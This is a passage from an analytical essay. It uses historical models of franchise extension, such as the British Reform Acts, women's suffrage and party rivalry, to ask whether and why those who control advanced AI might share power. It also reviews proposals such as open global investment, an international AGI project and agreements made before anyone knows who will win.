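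In the two middle rows, an elite that faces less frequent threats may have to extend the vote. In the last row, extending the vote fails because, with taxes capped at 20 percent, democracy would give a poor person only 7.36 per period. If AI controllers could easily move their computing or profits out of a government's reach, the cap would be even lower, and a vote over taxes would be worth less to everyone else.

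The second row is probably the most worrying for anyone who hopes that fear will lead AI controllers to share power. The public is still dangerous, but the elite has become so rich that occasional payments are enough to meet the threat. A 20 percent tax would give each poor person a net gain of 6.36 in any period with a threat, more than six times their ordinary income. AI controllers in that position could offer the public a large dividend and keep every decision for themselves, much as the German elite offered pensions and insurance.

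An AI company today has more reason to fear a government than a crowd. The same reasoning applies if *q* stands for how often public alarm makes lawmakers ready to act, and μ for the share of the company's value that would survive a government takeover. Lawmakers could believe voluntary commitments from a company under constant scrutiny, because breaking them would bring a quick response. When scrutiny comes only after a scandal, lawmakers have reason to insist on a statute or a binding outside board while they still have the public's attention.

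AI may also change *q*, how often people can threaten revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that people who live close together in cities may be able to do so more often. If automation scattered workers who now organise at their workplaces, threats would become rarer. If the elite could not use repression, rarer threats would strengthen the case for a lasting transfer of power, because people would have less reason to trust a temporary payment. But a government that could also use AI to watch its opponents and replace soldiers would face a lower cost of repression, κ, and would need to use repression less often. Whether ordinary people would keep enough leverage to make repression expensive is a separate dispute, but if they did not, the elite in the model would have no reason to share power.

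## The view that elites share power to get better government

An elite that fears nobody may still suffer from bad government. Lizzeri and Persico argue that this gave Britain's existing voters a reason of their own to widen the franchise. A politician who needs only a few votes can win them with private favours, such as jobs, pensions and cheap leases. When there are many voters, the same money buys too little for each of them, so politicians have to offer public goods instead.

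### Why favours win in a small electorate

Lizzeri and Persico start with an example that also works with twelve people. Each person has one coin, and only six of them can vote. A public good, such as a sewer system, would cost all twelve coins and be worth *G* coins to each person, voter or not. Suppose *G* is 3. One party announces a plan, a rival party responds with its own, and each voter supports the plan that gives them more.

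If the first party promises sewers, its rival can promise to tax everybody, including the people without a vote, and give the money to four of the six voters. Each of the four gets about 3 coins, just more than the sewers are worth to them, and their votes are enough to win the election. The first party would do even worse by promising cash, because the rival could promise nothing to one voter and use the savings to offer the other five more.

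When all twelve people can vote, the rival can still win over only four of them with twelve coins, and those four are now only a third of the electorate. The rival therefore does better by promising sewers too.

| | Six people vote | All twelve vote |
|---|---|---|
| Winning plan | Favours | Sewers |
| Four favoured voters get | 3 each | 3 each |
| Two other voters get | 0 | 3 each |
| Six people who start without a vote get | 0 | 3 each |

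Nobody in the old elite loses from the wider vote, and two of its six members gain. If the six don't know in advance which of them the parties will favour, they all have a reason to support reform.

The example works only if *G* is between 2 and 4. Below 2, the six voters would do better to take all twelve coins, two each. Above 4, twelve coins would buy fewer than three voters, so sewers would win even in the small electorate and the elite would not need reform to get them. With a smaller elite, the public good must be worth more for the example to work. If voters made up 1 percent of the population instead of half, they could take 100 coins each, so the good would have to be worth between 100 and 200 coins to each person.

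When there is no public good to provide, extending the vote only splits the same money among more people. Lizzeri and Persico prove that the elite then unanimously opposes the reform.

### When most of the elite wants reform

In the full model, parties can supply any amount of the public good, and voters have party loyalties as well as material interests. The parties give favours first to the groups that switch parties most easily for a better offer. As the public good becomes more valuable, the parties spend more on it, which leaves favours for fewer groups. Once more than half the elite receives no favours, a majority gains from a wider vote, because a larger electorate leads the parties to spend still more on the public good. Support is never unanimous, because the group that is easiest to sway always loses from reform.

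A majority of voters can want more of a public good without either party offering it. A party that offered it would win over some of the neglected voters, but many would stay with the other party out of loyalty, so it would gain fewer votes than it lost among the groups that had been getting favours. Parties are slow to propose reform for the same reason, since it mainly helps voters whose support doesn't depend on what they are offered. In the model, reform passes in a referendum of the elite if the public good is valuable enough. If reform has to come through a party's programme, voters must also care enough about the future to put it above their party loyalty.

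The result depends on how easily the new voters can be won over with favours. Lizzeri and Persico assume that they are harder to win over than existing voters, and show that the result also holds if they are equally easy to win over. New voters who were much easier to win over might get the favours instead. An elite that could choose its new voters would leave those people out, so in the model it has a reason to share power selectively.

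### Cholera, drains and the British vote

Britain's cities had the kind of problem the model requires. In the 1820s Manchester grew by 47 percent and Bradford by 78 percent, and many cities had unfiltered water, unpaved roads and no connected sewers. Life expectancy in large provincial cities was 29 years in the 1830s, more than ten years below the national figure, though the early data are thin and come mainly from Glasgow. Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831–32 and 62,000 in 1848–49. Wealth offered limited protection, and William Farr, who compiled the official mortality statistics, warned in 1838 that epidemics from London's East End "travel to the west and prove fatal".

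Town governments were unable to respond. Before 1835 most town councils chose their own members, and some leased town land to them at low rents. A member of Cambridge's council openly defended using town property for private profit. Joseph Parkes, secretary of the commission that investigated the councils, called municipal reform "the steam engine for the Mill built by Parliamentary Reform". The Municipal Corporations Act of 1835 let people who paid local property tax elect three-quarters of each council.

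Spending then changed much as the model predicts. Local government's share of all public spending rose from 17 percent in 1790 to 41 percent in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, clean water and paved roads. Poor relief fell from 2 percent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 percent for most of the rest of the century. In 1834, two years after the first Reform Act, Parliament also reduced poor people's say over relief by giving wealthier property owners up to six votes each in elections to the boards that ran it. An elite that was widening the vote to make redistribution believable would hardly have done this. Poor people may still have gained indirectly. Lizzeri and Persico note that Parliament legalised strikes after the 1867 reform, which probably raised wages, and that taxes weighed more heavily on the rich after 1870.

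Politicians did connect small electorates with waste. In 1822 Lord John Russell, who later helped lead the reform campaign, counted how MPs had voted on spending he considered wasteful. He found that 19 out of 20 members for boroughs with fewer than 500 people had supported it, compared with 47 out of 113 for boroughs with more than 5,000. Sir Robert Peel, the Conservative leader, told the Commons in 1835 that if he belonged to a town corporation he would have a "direct, personal, pecuniary interest" in seeing its money go to public purposes.

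The timing is the weakest part of the case. Cholera reached England in the autumn of 1831, months after the government had introduced its reform bill, so the epidemic cannot have started the reform. Manchester had no MP of its own before 1832, so many of the people who most needed drains were outside the elite that had to approve the reform. Some historians date the big rise in public health spending to the years after 1867. Until then, shopkeepers and other small taxpayers often used their new influence on councils to keep taxes down. In the model, any extension of the vote increases spending on public goods, but in many towns the first extension seems to have empowered people who opposed that spending. Jonathan Chapman has since tested this pattern town by town. The spending record is therefore better evidence of what the later reforms did than of why Parliament passed the first one.

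### Police, investment and soldiers

*The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* (Cox, Fresh and Saiegh 2023) also explains the 1832 Act by what better government could provide, in this case policing. Landowners had opposed professional police forces since the late seventeenth century because they feared the monarch would control them. The Whigs, the party that brought in the Reform Act, removed this objection in stages. They gave Parliament control over all civilian spending in 1831, and a year later made it harder for the Crown and its allies to control elections. The 1835 Act put town budgets under elected councils and required those councils to set up police forces. In 81 boroughs that had set up forces by 1836, policing made up an average of 23 percent of spending the following year.

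On this account, the vote works like the voting rights attached to company shares. Investors will not hand over money if they cannot check how managers use it, and taxpayers were similarly unwilling to fund a state they could not check.

Cox and colleagues also reinterpret the Swing riots of 1830, which supporters of the threat explanation treat as a warning of revolution. Towns with an arrested rioter from within ten kilometres later spent about 35 percent more per person on their new police than other towns did, though the difference is only marginally significant. MPs for counties with more riots were no more likely to talk about disorder in the reform debates. If the riots mattered mainly because they made policing expensive, then the middle class gained the vote partly so that it would help pay to control people who still could not vote.

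A state may also need people to invest. A ruler gains when farmers plant and merchants build, but can then gain again by seizing the results, and people who expect this will not invest. Fleck and Hanssen (2006), in *The Origins of Democracy*, argue that a wider share in government can solve the problem by letting investors block the seizure, and they find support for this in a comparison of ancient Greek city-states. Their later paper, *How Tyranny Paved the Way to Wealth and Democracy* (2011), finds that some trading cities solved it in the opposite way. Their divided elites backed a single ruler, a tyrant in the Greek sense, who built ports and aqueducts and standardised weights and measures. Many of these cities became broad democracies after these improvements had been made.

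Elites may also share power because they need soldiers to fight hard. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni 2008) considers an elite that depends on conscripts and can motivate them by promising money or the vote. If the elite would lose little in defeat, it offers neither. If defeat would be ruinous, the soldiers can believe a promise of money, because the elite will need them again and would risk ruin by cheating them. The vote is most likely when the danger lies between these extremes. Ticchi and Vindigni thus offer another explanation for Germany's welfare state. In their account, Prussia was unusually exposed to invasion, so its elite could offer land reform and later social insurance and still keep political power.

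Their theory covers only mass armies, since professional soldiers fight for pay. They list many countries that adopted universal suffrage during or just after a major war, but the theory doesn't explain all of these cases. Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands adopted it between 1915 and 1919 without having fought in the First World War.

### Which AI controllers would have this reason to share

A single AI controller would have no reason to share power in the Lizzeri-Persico model. In the twelve-person example, a lone ruler could take all 12 coins, which is better than sewers worth 3 coins to the ruler. If the sewers were worth more than 12 coins to the ruler, the ruler would build them without sharing power. Britain's elite needed reform because its members had to act through politicians who gained by favouring a few of them. A founder with complete control of an AI company, or a dictator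 who controls a national AI project, does not have that problem.

The explanation fits better when many people share control and someone has to compete for their support. For example, suppose a council of a hundred officials and company heads ran a government AI project. The council's chair might stay in office by giving contracts and computing time to the twenty members whose support was in doubt, while neglecting safety research that all hundred wanted. The eighty loyal members would then have a reason to bring in more voters.

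Instead of widening the electorate, they could ban the favours or replace the chair with a manager they trusted, much as Greek merchants backed a tyrant. If they did widen it, they might not need to extend the vote to the whole public. In the twelve-person example, nine voters are enough to make favours fail, because four bought votes are no longer a majority. The full model is more encouraging, since the neglected majority prefers a larger extension of the vote to a smaller one.

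The wealth that AI brings could also weaken the elite's motive to share power. In the full model, when every member of the elite gets some favours, the parties already supply as much of the public good as the elite wants, and every member opposes reform. AI profits might be large enough to provide favours to every member.

### Whether the benefits require a vote

The risk of an AI catastrophe is the closest modern match to cholera. A pandemic created with AI's help, or an AI system that escaped human control, could kill the system's owners along with everyone else. But a controller that wants more safety can order more tests or delay a release without giving anyone a vote. If several companies would each slow down only if they were sure their rivals would too, they might welcome a regulator that none of them could overrule. This would be real power-sharing, but the companies would benefit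 because the rules bound all their rivals, whether or not the public had a say in them.

A wider electorate might well choose more caution, because most people would bear the risks of AI but receive little of the profit. The public therefore has a good reason to want a vote, and the owners have a reason to refuse it unless they think they are taking more risk than is in their own interest.

Honest oversight comes closer to requiring outside power. Managers can hide failures from a company's owners, and officials can hide them from ministers. An auditor can find these failures without having a vote on decisions, but has reason to keep quiet if the managers can dismiss them. Owners could therefore gain by appointing an auditor with a fixed term, guaranteed access and the right to publish. If the auditor could also block the release of an AI model, the owners would have shared some power, though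 only with a few experts. Those who control AI also have much less reason to want oversight of themselves than of their subordinates, unless they need someone else's trust.

An AI company that wants outside money for data centres may have to offer investors binding rights to win their trust. Trusted rules for investors are therefore the strongest case for a vote among these goods. But the vote would go to people with capital, usually in proportion to how much they invested. Everyone else could end up worse off if the money paid for systems that watched or controlled them, much as middle-class taxes paid for the new police. A controller that could fund its own growth would not need to offer investors a vote.

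Some owners may also need customers. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (2025), AI replaces skilled workers, which may reduce demand for mass-produced goods and hurt the owners of the firms that produce them. In slides for an earlier version of the model, *Artificial Intelligence, The Collapse of the Middle Class, and Oligarchy* (2024), Saint-Paul asks whether the owners would then want to preserve the middle class. Only the owners have political power in the model, and the policy it considers is a basic income. Wanting to keep customers is therefore a motive to share benefits rather than power, since people can buy things without having a vote.

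### Moral public goods

People also care about things that bring them no personal benefit, such as the end of poverty in distant countries. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, although none of them cares enough to pay for it alone. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) argues that such goods could make the distribution of power very important if AI brings enormous wealth.

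Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each can spend it on a private project, such as simulated copies of themselves, or on something they all value, such as civilisations of happy people. Everyone values a galaxy spent on their own project a thousand times as much as one spent on the shared good, so each acting alone chooses the private project. If they all agree to fund the shared good, each gives up one galaxy of their private project and gets a million galaxies of the shared good, which they value a thousand times as much.

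A more detailed version has $100 trillion and 10 billion people, each of whom has the utility function

*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10<sup>−12</sup>)*g*

where *x* is what the person spends on basic needs, *y* is what they spend on private projects, and *g* is what everyone together spends on the shared good. The square root means that each extra dollar of basic needs adds less than the one before. A dollar for the shared good is worth only a five-billionth as much to the giver as a dollar for a private project. But if 10 billion people each give a dollar, every one of them gets 0.05 from the total, twice the 0.025 they gave up.

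| Who holds the money | Basic needs | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | Nothing |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

Spreading power does not secure shared goods unless people can also coordinate, and voluntary deals are fragile because everyone would rather let others pay. Forethought gives the example of a contract among 1,000 people who value each dollar spent on the shared good at 1 percent of a dollar spent on their own projects. If the contract takes effect only when 90 percent sign, it has about a one-in-three chance of success, even though each signer would pay $1 for a benefit worth $9. Forethought therefore favours spreading political power widely and having a government that can tax people to fund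 the shared goods they vote for.

The conclusion depends heavily on what people want. If they always spend a fixed share of their money on moral causes, as many seem to do today, neither coordination nor the distribution of power changes the total. Spreading power can even reduce that total. Suppose each person puts their first $1,000 of personal spending ahead of the shared good, even when everyone else contributes, and wants nothing more for themselves after that. One ruler would then spend nearly all of the $100 trillion on the shared good, while ten billion people would first spend $10 trillion on themselves. A majority could also agree to fund something bad, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

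Even where the argument for spreading power holds, it gives a ruler little reason to do so. In the detailed version, coordination raises an ordinary person's utility from 260 to 505. A person who owned all the money would start with a utility of about 2.5 trillion and fall to 505 by dividing the money equally, even if everyone then coordinated perfectly. The same formula implies that no group of fewer than about 5 billion people would gain by admitting more members, because each newcomer would take a share of the money the group spends on its own projects.

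Forethought describes one way a lone ruler might still fund the shared good. The ruler would have to believe that the universe contains many similar decision-makers, and that choosing the shared good is evidence that they will choose it too. Such a ruler could expect an enormous return on each dollar spent on the shared good, and could fund it without giving up any power.

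## The view that rivals within an elite bring in outsiders

The rivalry explanation applies when members of an elite want opposite things, whereas in the public-goods explanation they want much the same things and politicians fail to supply them. If landowners and factory owners disagree about trade or taxes, the party in government can try to settle the dispute by giving the vote to people who would take its side.

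### How a party picks its voters

Llavador and Oxoby (2004), in *Partisan Competition, Growth and the Franchise*, model a country with landowners, factory owners, industrial workers and farm workers. The government can tax everyone to promote industry, for instance by building railways. Landowners want no tax, because it costs them money and does nothing for their land. Factory owners want a moderate tax, and the richest of them want the lowest. Industrial workers want a higher tax than the typical factory owner does. Farm workers want a lower tax than industrial workers do, and perhaps none.

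Landowners and factory owners can always vote, but workers can vote only if their income is above a threshold. Whichever party wins an election carries out the median voter's wishes, so holding office matters mainly because the winner can reset the threshold before the next election. Industrial workers earn more than farm workers, so lowering the threshold gives them the vote first.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10 landowners, 15 factory owners, 24 industrial workers and 51 farm workers. Suppose also that farm workers want no tax and that industrial workers want a higher tax than any factory owner does.

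| Who votes | Median voter | Resulting tax |
|---|---|---|
| Landowners and factory owners | The third-richest factory owner | Low |
| The same, plus 10 industrial workers | The middle factory owner | Exactly what the factory owners' party wants |
| The same, plus all 24 industrial workers | The poorest factory owner | Higher than that party wants |
| Everyone | A landowner or farm worker | None |

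The factory owners' party gives the vote to only ten workers, just enough to offset the votes of the ten landowners. The landowners' party either keeps all workers out or admits everyone so that farm voters can outvote town voters. It would never admit only some workers, because that would raise the tax. If most farm workers had already moved into factories, admitting everyone would let town voters outvote farm voters, so the party would keep the electorate small.

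Llavador and Oxoby find this pattern in several countries. In their account, Bismarck gave German men the vote in 1867 and 1871 so that loyal country voters would outnumber the urban liberals, then introduced anti-socialist laws in 1878 once socialists began to benefit. In Denmark, the Liberal prime minister J. C. Christensen froze electoral reform when he suspected his party would not gain from it. In France, conservatives took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850.

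When the right to vote depends on income, the electorate can also grow without anyone deciding to share power. In Sweden, wages rose while the voting rules stayed the same, and the share of men in towns who could vote grew from 21 to 45 percent between 1872 and 1908.

The evidence is a set of short histories of eleven countries, which Llavador and Oxoby sort into types after the fact. These histories make the theory plausible, but it is hard to prove that leaders such as Bismarck had the motives attributed to them.

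### Britain in 1867

Britain's second Reform Act is the usual example of party rivalry widening the vote, but it fits the model less well than expected. In 1866 a Liberal government proposed to lower the property qualification for voting in the boroughs from £10 a year to £7. Some forty Liberals helped the Conservatives defeat the plan, and the government resigned. The Conservative Lord Derby then became prime minister without a majority, and Benjamin Disraeli led the party in the Commons. *Lord Derby* (2016), a short biography on the British government's history blog, describes Derby as determined to settle the reform question and thereby improve his party's reputation.

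Disraeli seems to have had a similar aim. The historian Robert Saunders, replying to a Reviews in History review of his book *Democracy and the Vote in British Politics, 1848-1867*, argues that the Conservatives' resistance to reform in 1832 had marked them as a party that distrusted the people. A bolder reform of their own might undo that reputation, which another Liberal one would have confirmed.

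The bill Disraeli introduced in March 1867 was cautious. It offered the borough vote to men who had lived in the same place for two years and paid local property taxes in person. Disraeli estimated that this would add 237,000 voters. To balance them, the bill created 305,000 votes through special qualifications, such as a university degree or £50 in savings, and second votes for wealthier householders.

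Carlisle, in *On the Second Reform Act, 1867*, describes how MPs from both parties then removed or weakened these safeguards. They cut the residence requirement to one year, struck out the special qualifications and most of the second votes, and gave the vote to men who paid their taxes through a landlord. MPs never voted on the scheme as a whole. According to Berlinski and Dewan (2010), in *Did the Extension of the Franchise Increase the Liberal Vote*, the number of registered voters rose by 97 percent across England, Wales and Scotland, and by 152 percent in the boroughs.

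Neither party's leaders had proposed anything so large. The Conservatives accepted it because, as a minority government, they could keep control of the bill and take credit for it only by giving way on its contents. Large reform demonstrations were taking place at the same time. Saunders thinks they kept Parliament from dropping the subject but did not determine how far the reform went.

Llavador and Oxoby treat the 1867 Reform Act as evidence for their model, since the Conservatives ended up supporting a wider vote than the Liberals had. But in their model, a landowners' party would have given the vote to farm workers. The Conservatives instead enfranchised workers in the towns, whom such a party should least want as voters, and farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884.

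Acemoglu and Robinson cite this mismatch as evidence against the whole rivalry explanation. They argue that the Act guaranteed a Conservative defeat because the party was strongest in the counties, where the electorate grew by less than half. The Liberals won comfortably in 1868. Berlinski and Dewan tested whether the new voters caused this win, using boroughs that kept the same boundaries and number of seats. They found no evidence that the Liberal vote rose most where the electorate had grown most, as it should have if new voters favoured the Liberals. More seats were contested, mainly because more Liberals stood, but the Liberal victory seems to have had other causes.

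Disraeli may therefore have given away less than Acemoglu and Robinson suppose. Carlisle also quotes the historian K. Theodore Hoppen, who thinks Disraeli used the redrawing of constituencies to build a system in which Conservative voters "counted for more". But these results don't show that the party gained from the new voters, and Carlisle doubts the old story that Disraeli cared only about beating the Liberals.

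The 1867 Act seems to have come more from bargaining for votes than from a careful choice of allies. The Conservatives needed votes from outside their party to pass anything, and they had to concede more and more to get them. A government with a secure majority could have kept its safeguards, and a company or government with an unchallenged lead in AI would be in a similarly strong position.

### Newcomers who want protection

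Outsiders may also press for a share of power themselves. *Inequality and Democratisation*, a paper by Ansell and Samuels that they expanded into a book in 2014, argues from the case of people who are growing rich in trade or industry while a landed elite still rules. Because the elite can tax them at will or seize their property, these people want a share in government to protect what they own. The usual assumption is the reverse, that the excluded want power in order to tax the rich.

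In their model, the newcomers will rebel if

*p* × (income under their own government − income under the elite) > cost of rebelling

where *p* is their chance of winning, which rises with their wealth relative to the elite's. Suppose they earn 100, the elite takes 40 percent, and they would tax themselves at only 10 percent. Leaving out public services, a successful rebellion would be worth 30 to them. With a 20 percent chance of success, the expected gain is 6, so they will not rebel if rebelling costs 12. If their income doubles and their chance of winning rises to 40 percent, the expected gain becomes 24. The elite then has reason to let them in before they fight.

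The model still involves a threat of force, but the threat comes from the prosperous. Poorer people play no part in the basic version and do not gain the vote in it. Unusually, the model also predicts that inequality in land makes democracy less likely, because the landed elite has more to lose, while inequality caused by a growing industrial sector makes it more likely. Ansell and Samuels contrast Britain in 1867, which had a Gini score of 0.51, with China in 1880, which had a score of 0.24. A score of 0 means equal incomes and 1 means that one person has everything. This comparison cannot settle whether the prediction is right, because the two countries differed in many other ways.

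Acemoglu and Robinson discuss a related theory, sometimes called the middle-class drive, in which the middle class pushes for a wider franchise, partly to shift politics in its own favour. They compare it to the work of the sociologist Barrington Moore. But the middle class may lose from a wider franchise. In the earlier example of ten voters, the two who earned 50 became poorer once the seven who earned 10 could vote for a tax. A middle class has reason to bring in poorer voters only if it shares some aim with them, such as cheaper imported food, that matters more to it than the extra tax.

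AI companies resemble the newcomers in Ansell and Samuels's account. They are gaining wealth quickly under governments that could regulate them heavily or take them over, so they have good reason to want courts and legislatures that can stop a ruler from seizing a company. Such limits might benefit everyone, but the companies could equally settle for guarantees that cover only themselves.

### Votes for women

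The rivalry explanation works best for women's suffrage, since women rarely threatened revolution. *Women & the Vote* (Teele 2020) concentrates on countries where some men could already vote, about 44 percent of those that have enfranchised women. In these countries, politicians supported reform when they faced serious competition and believed women would favour their party.

This helps explain some sudden changes of mind. Quebec's Liberals switched to supporting women's suffrage in 1939, when they were vulnerable and hoped women's votes would help them win. Chilean conservatives expected support from Catholic women. Among 32 countries in Europe, Latin America and Central Asia, the leaders who presided over reform were spread almost evenly across left, centre and right, so reform did not require progressive beliefs.

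Parties also tried to choose which women to admit. Norway began in 1907 with women who had property, and Britain's 1918 Act left out younger and poorer women. Teele attributes such limits to conservative parties that could not stop reform but could limit it to women less likely to vote against them. Llavador and Oxoby's factory owners do the same when they admit only ten workers.

Competition alone was not enough, because politicians also had to know how women would vote and have some way of reaching them. Suffrage organisations provided both. Teele partly attributes the late reforms in France and Switzerland to more cautious suffrage movements. Turkey is an exception, since women there gained the vote without a large local campaign.

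Women's suffrage in the American West is harder to explain by party competition alone. Braun and Kvasnicka (2010), in *Men, Women, and the Ballot*, find that the shortage of women was the most important reason why western states and territories gave women the vote first. One plausible explanation is that men gave up less influence where there were few women to share it with. If so, those who control advanced AI should be most willing to share power with groups too small to outvote them.

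### Giving models away

A company that trails in the AI race can seek outside support by releasing open-weight models. It may lose little revenue, because few customers would pay full price for a weaker model. Competition from the free model also forces the leader to charge less. Programmers who adopt the model write tools for it and find its faults, which makes the company's next model more attractive.

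Open release gives users some lasting protection against being cut off, because they can keep using the model even if the developer closes down or changes its mind. But a large model needs expensive hardware, and a downloaded copy soon falls behind newer ones. Open release is also still benefit-sharing, so the developer keeps control of what comes next.

As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the strongest closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, by some months. A November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees describes American companies adopting the Chinese models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. This fits the view that trailing developers use openness to win supporters, although a developer might also release models for prestige or because its government wants it to.

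A developer that took the lead might lose this motive, much as Christensen lost interest in reform once his party had won office. It could earn more by charging for its best model, and it could stop releasing new models, though nobody could withdraw those it had already released.

### Bringing in allies as owners or members

A controller can instead offer its allies a formal position. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025), the allies are shareholders. One or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) and let people and governments worldwide buy shares. Even rival powers could invest, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose special taxes on them.

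Powerful people who owned part of the company would protect it, because they would lose money if a government seized it. Rival countries would get a share of the profits and some influence, which might make them less willing to take risks in a race. Bostrom thinks that today's arrangements already roughly resemble the model, and that the model is more practical than a new world institution because it relies on ordinary property law.

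Whether this shares power depends on how many votes each share carries. Bostrom suggests, purely as an illustration, three classes of share with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Suppose 90 percent of shares are in the lowest class, 9 percent in the middle and 1 percent in the highest.

| Votes per share | Portion of profits | Portion of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 8% |
| 10 | 9% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 85% |

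The founders could sell 99 percent of the profits and still win every vote. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread, but a company that wanted capital and protectors without giving up control could obviously get them by selling profits but not votes.

Bostrom also argues that open investment would be more equal than a project run by the US government alone. World share ownership has a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence either way. The comparison also equates owning shares with having a say, which is inaccurate if some shares carry a thousand times as many votes as others.

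Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes member states as allies. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries important to the supply of advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later, and the plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely.

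The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, so it could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and whether to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so at least five other founders would have to agree with the United States. The other founders would hold only 15 percent between them, so even all the founders together would have 67 percent, barely enough. The plan offers real power-sharing on these questions because the United States could not decide them alone.

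The United States might accept such limits because the other founders could share the cost, send skilled researchers and guarantee supplies of chips. They could also threaten to refuse to sell it the machines that make advanced chips, to sell those machines to China, or to start a rival project. Forethought admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but thinks governments would act differently if they believed AGI was close.

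Countries outside the project would get much less. If they stopped training the most advanced models, they would receive mainly benefits: cheap access, a small share of the equity and a promise that the members would not use AI against their sovereignty. The plan distinguishes countries whose help the United States needs from those whose good behaviour it can secure with such benefits.

### Sharing before anyone knows who will win

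Rivals may also share power with each other. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers a race in which the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take control of nearly all future resources. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble on everything or nothing. Like insurance, such an agreement would have to be made before the outcome is known.

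A simple version shows how the gains from a deal depend on the odds. Suppose that each side values a share *s* of all future resources at √*s*, so a quarter of everything is half as good as the whole. The leader wins the race with probability *p*, and the loser gets nothing. Without a deal, the leader's expected value is *p* × √1 = *p*. A guaranteed share is at least as good if √*s* ≥ *p*, so the leader will accept *p*² or more. By the same reasoning, the other side will accept (1 − *p*)² or more. The amount left over is

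1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

and the two sides can divide it however they like, with both better off than in the race.

Both sides dislike losing more strongly in Forethought's own example, where the winner gets 10,000 units, the loser gets 1, and each side values every tenfold increase equally. The last column gives the surplus with these assumptions.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Least the other side accepts | Left to divide | Left to divide in Forethought's example |
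|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% | 60% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% | 9% |

In the simple version, an equal split is possible only while the leader's chance of winning is below about 71 percent. In Forethought's example, the limit is about 92 percent. Above the limit, a deal can still help both sides, but the weaker side gets less as the leader's chance rises.

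Waiting therefore tends to shrink the surplus. If the odds are even today and one side or the other will have a 90 percent chance next year, the surplus will fall from 50 to 18 percent whichever side pulls ahead. More generally, the expected surplus in the simple version falls by twice the variance of next year's *p*. The odds might move closer to even, which would raise the surplus, but they are equally likely to move the same amount the other way, which would lower it by more.

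Forethought proves the same result for its own example, even if one side is well ahead. The stronger side may want to hold out, since delay can raise its average share. But the weaker side can offer it a better deal now than it would get by waiting, by giving it some of the surplus that delay would destroy.

The result depends on both sides agreeing about the odds. If each believes it has an 80 percent chance of winning, each will demand 64 percent, for a total of 128 percent. This is a serious weakness because each side in an AI race knows what its own unreleased models can do but has to guess about its rival's. The deal also requires both sides to dislike risk. A leader who values twice the resources exactly twice as much will accept no less than *p*, and if the rival values resources the same way, there is no surplus to divide. Leaders who want to spread their own values as widely as possible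 might value resources this way.

Such a deal would stop either power from ruling alone, if anyone could enforce it after one side pulled ahead. It would not give the public in either country more say.

### When rivals centralise power or shut outsiders out

Rivalry can also concentrate power. A government that fears losing a race has reason to move fast, keep secrets and let fewer people decide. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project while it was building the first atomic bombs. Harry Truman did not know about it as vice-president.

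Some proposals that bring in allies would also remove competitors. In one version of Bostrom's model, a single company buys its rivals while the government waives antitrust law and restricts other firms' access to chips. Forethought's international project would ban members from training the most advanced models outside the project. Forethought wants a monopoly so that the project can slow down at dangerous moments, but lists concentration and abuse of power among the project's disadvantages relative to regulated private companies. If either plan succeeded, its members would have fewer rivals to outbid and less need for new supporters.

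Rivals can also agree to keep outsiders out. Llavador and Oxoby describe how elites in Italy and Spain, whose economic interests had merged, fixed election results between them and delayed a wider franchise until around the First World War. AI companies could do something similar by dividing up markets or supporting rules that only existing companies could afford to follow.

Rivals within an elite will compete to bring in outsiders if they want different things, if none can win with its present supporters, and if the newcomers can tip the balance. They will find it easier to collude if they are few, can watch each other closely and can keep new competitors out. Power can be centralised if just one rival gets far enough ahead, or a government is strong enough to take over the rivals, before either has to make concessions.

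Several AI companies are still close competitors, so outsiders can bargain for something. Investors and chip-making countries have the strongest position because they control things the companies need. Most people can bargain only as customers, which gets them better or cheaper products, and as voters if they live in a democracy. A political party could offer voters binding control over AI, but it would have to believe that enough of them would choose a government on that issue. Suffrage organisations took decades to persuade politicians of something similar about women.

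## The view that rulers share power from strength, to be accepted as legitimate

A ruler has legitimacy when others believe the ruler is entitled to decide. This belief helps even a ruler whom nobody threatens. Officials who hold it carry out orders without extra pay or close supervision, courts and allies go along with decisions they dislike, and a successor is more likely to take over without a fight.

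Legitimacy also reduces the force a government needs. Suppose a government can punish 20,000 people a year for breaking a rule that applies to a million. It can punish every offender if 1 percent disobey, but only one in ten if 20 percent do, and more people will then see that disobedience is fairly safe.

Rulers can also win acceptance through tradition, religion or rising living standards without sharing power. The need for legitimacy gives a ruler reason to share power only if people insist on a say in return for their acceptance, or if the ruler expects that they soon will.

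### Why a strong party might allow free elections

In *The Strength to Concede*, Slater and Wong (2013) ask why some of the world's strongest authoritarian parties introduced democracy. The first part of their answer is that a military government that accepts democracy has to leave office, while a ruling party only has to hold fair elections, which it may win.

They think a party is most likely to take this risk when it has advantages that would still help it in a fair election, such as a record of economic growth, but has suffered a setback suggesting its dominance has peaked. Its leaders must also want a new source of legitimacy to slow its decline. A successful party's main weakness may be that nobody freely elected it, and it can remove that weakness by holding a free election it expects to win.

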